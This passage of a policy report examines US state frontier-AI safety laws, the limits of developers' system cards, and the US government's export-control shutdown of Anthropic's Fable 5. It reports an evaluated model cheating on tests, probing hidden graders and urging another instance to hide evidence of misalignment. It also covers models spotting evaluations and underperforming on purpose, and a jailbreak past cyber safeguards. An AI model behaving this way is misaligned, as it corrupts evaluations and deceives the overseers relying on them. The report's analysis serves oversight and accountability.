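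### Where the three kinds of duty appear

| What SB 53 requires | Kind of duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Disclosure | Large developers |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Disclosure | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Disclosure | Large developers |
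| Report critical safety incidents | Disclosure | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Accuracy | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Accuracy | Large developers |
| Implement and comply with the framework | Conduct | Large developers |

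A large developer that breaches any of these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes a misleading report breaks the law but faces no penalty under it.

The accuracy duty has an exception for a developer's statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the employee who wrote Larkfield's card reported the 97% figure without knowing that another team had tested long conversations. The employee was honest, but a company that doesn't show its test results to the people writing its safety documents would struggle to argue that the statement was reasonable.

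SB 53 also directly contradicts the strong claim for disclosure, in a clause that makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other law and relieves no one of those other duties. Ana Reyes couldn't sue Larkfield under SB 53, but the law wouldn't stop her from suing for negligence. The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law doesn't impose the general duty of care that SB 1047 would have.

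### A conduct duty that the company writes

The duty to follow their own frameworks is the only part of SB 53 that regulates how developers manage catastrophic risk, rather than what they say about it. But a developer writes its own framework and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a material change, and the law doesn't expressly bar it from acting on the change before then. Larkfield could arguably lower its 95% filter requirement to 70% on Monday, release L-3 on Tuesday, and publish the new framework four weeks later. If it told customers in the meantime that it was following its published framework, it would breach the accuracy duty. If it said nothing, the attorney general would have to argue that the old version still bound it.

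A company can also have more than one set of safety rules. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework is much thinner and defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic's more detailed commitments stay voluntary.

SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit this definition too, so the attorney general could try arguing that both documents bind the company. Even if that argument failed, a false claim that Anthropic had followed the policy could be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

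The policy analyst Dean Ball, cited by Gallagher, makes a reasonable case for letting companies write the rules. He argues that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, which arguably makes SB 53's lack of detailed requirements a strength. But the law then depends heavily on someone being able to say what a company's rules mean, and a dispute over that meaning arose five weeks after the law took effect.

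### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model was this capable. But the model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, which used hacking puzzles, flawed web applications and a simulated network. OpenAI therefore treated it as High as a precaution, "activating the associated safeguards".

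Fortune (2026) reported on release day that under the framework, OpenAI would not release a High model without first putting safeguards in place. The dispute was over which safeguards the framework required. Some, such as restricting the most advanced features to trusted users, protect against people misusing the model. Others, which OpenAI calls safeguards against *misalignment*, protect against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities.

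The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework. The group reads the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, and it alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation on February 10 and noted that it could become the first test of the law.

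OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied. It said the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". According to OpenAI, the safety report published with the model had clarified that the framework's extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

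Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

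OpenAI's own card gives the critics some support on autonomy. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex could take on "long-running tasks" and that a technique for condensing its working memory enabled "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". Neither phrase proves that the model had the kind of autonomy the framework was concerned with, but a company that advertises a model's ability to work for long periods should explain why that doesn't amount to such autonomy. OpenAI also took precautions on cyber because it couldn't rule out High capability, yet relied on the tests it had for autonomy, which it couldn't measure definitively either. The two cases aren't quite parallel, since the model had passed every cyber threshold while OpenAI says the autonomy tests came out negative.

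The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December, no public enforcement action appears to have followed. The issue came up again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported then that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

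### Whether a system card can reinterpret a framework

The dispute is almost entirely about whether disclosure is enough. Gallagher notes that the card's introduction refers to the "associated safeguards", while on page 29 OpenAI acknowledges that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction could have gotten the wrong idea. But OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document, so a charge that it misled people would be fairly weak. OpenAI would have more trouble answering the charge that it didn't do what its framework required.

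If OpenAI's explanation only clarified the framework, OpenAI didn't need to amend it, but the published wording has to allow that reading. If the explanation changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and a passage in one model's system card is not a modified framework. A change also wouldn't excuse an earlier breach.

Fortune's July report suggests that the framework required misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. If so, and if OpenAI's staff were using the model widely before February 5, the safeguards were due before the system card existed. The card could then help OpenAI only as evidence of what the framework had meant earlier.

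SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, which favors the accused. A framework is neither a contract nor a law. SB 53 does require courts to interpret the act itself liberally to achieve its purposes, which may slightly favor the stricter reading of a framework.

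OpenAI's argument deserves some weight. Nobody can write a framework that covers every future model, so somebody will have to interpret it, and it is better to publish that interpretation than to keep it in an internal memo. If every honest clarification counted as a violation, companies would write vaguer frameworks or stop explaining their reasoning.

The problem is that a company interprets its framework when it has a model ready to sell. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that such commitments create "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model lacks the relevant capabilities. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

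Gallagher gives another example from before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model if it lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, explaining that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If a developer can add an exception on release day, its thresholds don't restrain it much.

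Suppose Larkfield's framework had promised a filter that stops "95% of dangerous requests", without mentioning long conversations. In the system card, Larkfield reports the 97% and 70% figures and explains that its promise always referred to single messages. Larkfield has disclosed everything and misled nobody, but people who read the framework beforehand would reasonably have expected the 95% rate to cover long conversations too. The card is evidence of what Larkfield meant, but a court shouldn't treat it as conclusive, because that would let Larkfield decide for itself whether it had kept its promise.

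### What the attorney general would have to prove

If the attorney general sued OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, the court would first have to decide what the Preparedness Framework required when OpenAI released the model or began using it internally. If the court adopted the Midas Project's reading, it would then only have to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards met the required standard. OpenAI's statement that they might not *appear* to meet it would be awkward for the company, but is not quite an admission that they fell short.

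If the court adopted OpenAI's reading, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the court should decide if OpenAI's judgment was right, or only if the company followed its own process and reached a reasonable conclusion. The choice would affect every developer, because most threshold judgments are inferences from incomplete evidence. If courts generally deferred to the company, a developer that carefully documented its reasoning would rarely lose, and the conduct duty would nearly become another disclosure duty.

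SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, so OpenAI's good faith could defeat a charge that the card was misleading, but not a charge that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. An honest mistake would probably still reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on severity.

The court would also have to count the violations, and the statute doesn't define a violation. The court might treat a release as a single violation or count each day without the safeguards separately. Nolan reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how long a breach lasts. Even a generous count would produce a small sum by European standards, since California would need to prove several hundred violations at the maximum penalty to match the €600 million that Larkfield could owe under the AI Act. A ruling on how to read a framework would matter more than the money.

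Much of the evidence would be inside the company. SB 53 helps a little by prohibiting developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations to the attorney general. The protection covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation. But SB 53 itself gives no official the power to test a model or stop its release.

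### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, ended up close to SB 53. The state legislature passed an earlier version in the summer of 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the agreed text "dials back" developers' duties and that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

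The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the entire 2025 article and replaced it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that much of the replacement came from California's law. The new article does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so any such ban in the 2025 version is no longer law.

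The RAISE Act's one remaining ban on release doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contact people, and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Larkfield would have to file the statement before selling L-3 in New York, but the Act wouldn't stop the sale if Larkfield's framework allowed a 70% filter.

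New York is stricter than California in some other ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of its approach. Larkfield would therefore find it harder to comply by writing only "appropriate safeguards", although the law still sets no standard for how good the safeguards must be. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

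A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write regulations. The act specifically allows it to consider further reporting and publication requirements, which could give New York much more information than California gets. But the act doesn't clearly let the office set safety standards for models. Like SB 53, the act leaves duties under other laws in place.

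### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 7, 2026. It repeats most of California's requirements and New York's 72-hour deadline, but also requires an annual independent audit. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls SB 315 the first US law to require one. Developers must register with the state from January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

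Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and take no copies.

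The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and publication requirements. It must also describe any material deviations, explain the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the law still allows redactions. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, generally gets a signatory's Model Report in full.

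In the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, a developer that fails to get an audit faces the same penalty as one that breaks its own framework. The maximum penalties, which Latham & Watkins confirms for the signed law, match New York's. As in New York, only the attorney general can sue for those penalties, but the agency that registers developers can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement.

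The audit tests compliance, not safety, so Larkfield can pass if its framework permits a 70% filter. But in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an Illinois auditor would have to decide whether the company had deviated from the disputed clause and explain that conclusion in a report that is at least partly public. That would provide an independent interpretation alongside the company's own. It wouldn't bind a court, and because the audits are annual, it might not appear until months after the model went on sale.

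## What system cards leave out

Disclosure can satisfy a duty only if the documents contain the relevant facts. So far, published system cards and similar reports have usually included test results but much less about the methods behind them. They seldom explain what access the testers had or who paid them, and many companies don't show how well their safeguards work. The leading developers do better than average, but even their cards can look complete without giving a reviewer enough information to judge the risk.

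### Scoring the documents

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, released between October 2023 and February 2025. Developers wrote some of the reports and outside testers wrote the rest. The paper scores each report 0 (missing), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine features.

The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on stating their limitations (1.30) and describing what they tested (1.25). They scored lowest on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid, and on access and resources (0.35). Only 7 of the 20 reports described what access, computing power or time the testers had. Only 3 discussed selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those passages tended to be about people hired for human comparisons, not the main evaluators. No report specified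 what kind of change would make its results obsolete.

These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. A report that admitted nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, could get full marks for review. Scores also varied within a single company, with four Google DeepMind documents from June to December 2024 averaging between 0.56 and 1.44, so confidentiality can't fully explain the gaps. Nobody appears to have scored the much longer system cards of 2026 in the same way.

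*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. That drop is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. Many indicators also cover topics such as energy use, which are of little use to a safety reviewer.

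Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a capability score comes from memorized answers.

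*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models. The three searched each model's documentation and voted on whether it covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. Each topic was worth 4 points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on a topic. The largest losses were 148 points on deceptive behavior, 124 on hallucinations (invented facts), and 116 on child safety.

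In that study, xAI was among the leaders with about 80%. But in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, it scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last. In July 2026, the expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI a D- for risk assessment. The studies covered different models and asked different questions, which explains part of the disagreement. But *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns more generally that completeness scores measure how well a developer documented a test, not how rigorous the test was. A developer could therefore present a high score as proof of good testing, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

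The safety index comes closest to a 2026 grading of frontier developers' testing. Its reviewers looked at evidence from nine companies, including their system cards. The highest grade for risk assessment was a C+, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received. But the Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Comparing models from public data is also difficult. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) had to estimate 13 of the 70 values behind its comparison of models, and describes the result as illustrative.

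### One model, three time horizons

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single published number can leave out. METR (2026) reported on June 26 that it had tried to measure the model's *50% time horizon*. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

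Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work.

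The evaluators could count the cheating attempts in three ways:

| How the evaluators count cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

To see why the estimates come out in this order, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. Without cheating, it succeeds in three and fails in three. It cheats in the other four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its horizon is probably below 20 hours. If the evaluators discard the four cheating attempts, its success rate is 50%, so its horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, its success rate is 70%, so its horizon is longer than 20 hours.

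None of these methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success can overstate it. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the second interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement.

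Suppose a system card said only that an independent evaluator had measured a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The statement would be true, and the number would come from the evaluator's standard method. But a reader would probably assume it was about as reliable as earlier measurements, such as METR's estimate of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That estimate had a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and the single figure was a reasonable summary.

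Adding the confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours to the card wouldn't fix this, because the interval reflects only the statistical uncertainty that remains once cheating is counted as failure. Both of the other estimates fall outside it. If a safety framework required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, the scoring method could determine whether Sol needed them.

A system card that reported only one number would also leave out the cheating, which is itself relevant to safety. A reviewer deciding whether to trust Sol with a company's computer systems might care more about its tendency to exploit bugs than about its time horizon.

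The evaluators still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. They based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with them, so readers would also need those scores to check the conclusion.

The post also explains the terms of the evaluation, which most of the reports in the *Audit Cards* survey left out. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The evaluators signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The evaluators say this review did not change their conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied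 on nonpublic information, so they warn readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A system card that described such a test as "independent" without disclosing these terms would leave out information a reviewer needs.

### Weak tests, and models that notice them

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model's score can depend on the prompts, the tools it can use, and how many attempts it gets. Suppose Larkfield had given L-3 one attempt at each virology question, without web search, and the model had scored 18%. That is below the 20% threshold in Larkfield's framework, so Larkfield could have released L-3 without a filter. With web search and several attempts, the same model might have scored 31%. A card that reported only the 18% would be accurate, but customers who gave L-3 better tools would have a more dangerous model than the one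 Larkfield described.

A developer has some reason not to try too hard to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, since a higher score can lead to expensive safeguards. Some do make the effort, and the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests for autonomous research and scheming. But only some of the reports that Staufer and colleagues read described in detail the software that testers had built around the model. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks an ability or the test failed to draw it out.

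A model may also detect that it is being tested. Safety tests are useful evidence only if the model behaves much the same way outside them. Suppose Larkfield runs L-3 through 1,000 scenarios designed to make it break a rule, and it breaks the rule in 10. Larkfield reports a rate of 1% in the system card. But if L-3 detected that 600 of the scenarios were tests and never broke the rule in those, its rate in the other 400 was 2.5%, which is probably a better guide to what customers will see.

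Larkfield can make that correction only if it knows which 600 scenarios L-3 recognized as tests. If testers can see the chain of thought, they can search it for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation", but a model may not write down every suspicion, so a count of these remarks is better read as a minimum. Test recognition can also distort capability tests, because a model that expects a high score to lead to restrictions could underperform on purpose.

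METR observed substantial situational awareness in Sol and found the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. The evaluators still found this somewhat reassuring, because Sol misbehaved so openly that they thought OpenAI would probably catch anything worse, such as a model that systematically sought power.

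If a later model showed far fewer of these tendencies, it might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. Its system card could be identical in either case. According to METR, no traditional pre-release test can distinguish the two cases, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Cards that age, and risks nobody tested

A system card describes a model at one moment, but the developer keeps changing the product. After publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk in a later model's card, which a customer still using Opus 5 might never open. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely revised their documentation after major capability updates or safety changes. In the transparency index, all 13 companies published a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not disclose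 how they number and retire versions of a model. Without that information, a reader may not know which version a test result describes.

Suppose customers complain that Larkfield's filter blocks harmless chemistry homework, so Larkfield loosens it two months after release. The filter now stops 88% of dangerous single messages instead of 97%. The model itself hasn't changed, so Larkfield could argue that SB 53 doesn't require a new transparency report. Unless the system card includes a warning or an expiry condition, readers will keep relying on the 97% figure.

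Untested risks are even harder to see. Nine of the 13 companies in the index published a list of the risks they had considered, but Wan and colleagues caution that these lists may be narrower than those of researchers or policymakers. A risk that isn't on the developer's list usually doesn't appear in the card. For example, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research.

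Readers can't tell from a general disclaimer whether the developer found a problem or was only being cautious. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the documentation of models whose weights anyone can download. Safety sections often said something like "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer had tested for it, what failures it had seen, or what kinds of attack made the model less safe.

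### What developers say in reply

Developers have good reasons to leave some things out. The best is security, since full transcripts of a biology test could teach someone how to make a weapon. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) accepts this concern but suggests that companies redact the transcripts or send the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security. Security is therefore a weak reason to withhold the same facts from a regulator.

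The second reason is trade secrets. This applies to elicitation, since a rival could profit from a technique that gets better performance from a model. But a competitor would gain very little from most of the missing facts, such as how many attempts L-3 got at each question, whether cheating counted as failure, or who paid the evaluator.

Length is a reasonable worry too. The Opus 5 card is already more than 190 pages long, and experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Thorough reporting also takes time that small evaluators may not have. But the missing facts don't need much space. The post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives all three time horizons, the available intervals, the access and the contract terms in roughly a thousand words. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that the documentation for every high-impact model share 20 to 30 core fields,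 partly because they found information about usage under 97 different headings.

Developers can also truthfully say that they don't know how often a model recognizes a test. Nobody can reliably measure this, and a rule that demanded a precise figure would lead developers to report a false one. But a developer can disclose its uncertainty, as METR did when it published three estimates and said that it trusted none of them.

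Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits may be another motive. Only 7 of the 23 companies they contacted agreed to prepare a transparency report, compared with 14 the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

Some developers volunteer damaging findings anyway, as Anthropic did with the blackmail results for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI monitored Sol's internal use and told METR about the incidents it found, including the attempts to conceal evidence. These examples show that developers can report embarrassing facts without revealing their training methods or helping criminals, though not that they reported every such fact. Still, a reviewer has more reason to trust a company that reports some of its failures than one that reports none.

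### A checklist for full disclosure

A developer would probably have to fill the gaps above, in its system card or a confidential annex, before it could fairly claim full disclosure. A clear written statement is nearly enough for some items, but for others the reviewer also needs access to the model or the company's records.

| What the developer would disclose | Why a reviewer needs it | Is text enough? |
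|---|---|---|
| The exact version tested, with or without its filters | The product on sale may differ | No. The reviewer needs to compare the tested version with the one in use |
| Every relevant safety test, including unfavorable and abandoned ones | A developer can pick the best results | No. The reviewer needs the test logs |
| Prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing power | A weak test makes a model look safe | Partly. The reviewer can spot an obviously weak setup, but must run a stronger test to learn what it missed |
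| The scoring rule, the treatment of cheating, and results under other reasonable rules | One choice can change the result many times over | Mostly |
| How often the model voiced suspicion of a test, and how testers looked for it | Good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use | No. The reviewer needs the chain of thought and data from internal monitoring |
| How well each safeguard works against each kind of attack | An average or a best case hides the weak point | No. The reviewer needs to attack the safeguards |
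| Incidents in testing and internal use, how much use the developer monitored, and what the monitor could miss | A count means little without a total | No. The reviewer needs incident and monitoring records |
| Who ran each test, what access they had, who paid them, and who could edit or block their report | Evaluators may have conflicts of interest or restrictions | Mostly, if the developer attaches the contract |
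| Known risks that nobody tested, with reasons | Silence can look like safety | Mostly |
| Changes that would make the results obsolete, and the date of the last check | Cards age | Partly. The reviewer needs records of later changes |

Existing rules cover only part of this. Staufer and colleagues compared 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that only 2 called for reports to state the evaluators' access and resources, while 8 covered the integrity of the process. One of the 2 was the EU's rules, including a draft of its Code of Practice. The final Code, which calls for random test samples, comes closer to the checklist than SB 53, which requires only summaries.

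Even if Larkfield's card gave both filter figures, a reviewer with only the card couldn't tell whether Larkfield had run a third test, perhaps in another language, and left it out. More text from Larkfield wouldn't settle this, because the reviewer would have to trust that text too.

Reviewers also need different kinds of access for different items. To rerun the virology test, a reviewer only needs to query the model with the filter off, which even a limited outside audit can include. To check for missing tests, the reviewer needs the logs. To investigate test recognition, the reviewer needs to see how the model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested, mostly through records of real use inside the company. Even those records might not be enough if the model also behaves there as if it were being monitored.

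## How government reviewers have used developers' disclosures

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it, even though it had disclosed a good deal about the model beforehand. The company had tested the model's safeguards with US and UK officials and had said publicly that it probably couldn't prevent every way around them. When another company found one, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut the model down. The episode is probably the best evidence so far of how much a government feels bound by a developer's earlier disclosures.

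### What Anthropic said before the launch

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on June 9. Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was available only to trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for defending critical software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its classifiers sent risky requests to a weaker model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), pre-launch testers included the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organizations. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that lets a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards.

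In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that AISI had made progress toward one in a brief initial test. The company aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

Officials apparently knew the launch date too. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company told the government about the release several times, and the government did not object.

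*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had earlier given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The news reportedly damaged their trust in Anthropic.

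### The order of June 12

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way around the safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another subject. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

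At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the license requirement the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

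The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of that day. The administration's comes mostly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Sacks gave his version on X, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Kessler answered questions at a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered in July. Anthropic gave its fullest account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

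| Point in dispute | Anthropic's side | The administration's side |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat | Officials asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused |
| The seriousness of the bypass | It was minor, and every other model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code | It got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos |
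| The reason for the order | The Amazon report, as far as Anthropic could tell | The government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model |

Both accounts of the warning may be partly true. A demand to act within 90 minutes gives a company a small chance to fix the problem, and an official told Axios that the talks had gone on for hours that day.

An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Two days after the order, Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

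Amazon's report and the government's evaluation could settle the dispute, but neither appears to be public. Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She was not assessing any other evidence the government may have had.

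Kessler's testimony also leaves unclear when the government did its evaluation. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. The government may have finished its evaluation before the launch and apparently let the launch go ahead anyway, or it may have started after Jassy's call, which would have left it about a day to do the work.

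### Export law and the developer's candor

Lutnick relied on two powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

Neither power depends on what a developer has disclosed. A foreign military could want to use a model even if its developer has been fully candid about it. Anthropic's disclosures therefore couldn't serve as a defense, and as far as outsiders can tell, the government hadn't accused the company of breaking a law.

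Commerce's claim of authority is doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Mayer Brown grants that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given what was publicly known about the models' offensive abilities, but it found no precedent for using such a worry to impose a license requirement covering every foreign person in the world.

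### How the controls ended

Anthropic spent the next few days arguing that the bypass was minor. By June 16 the talks had reached an impasse, with the controls still in place.

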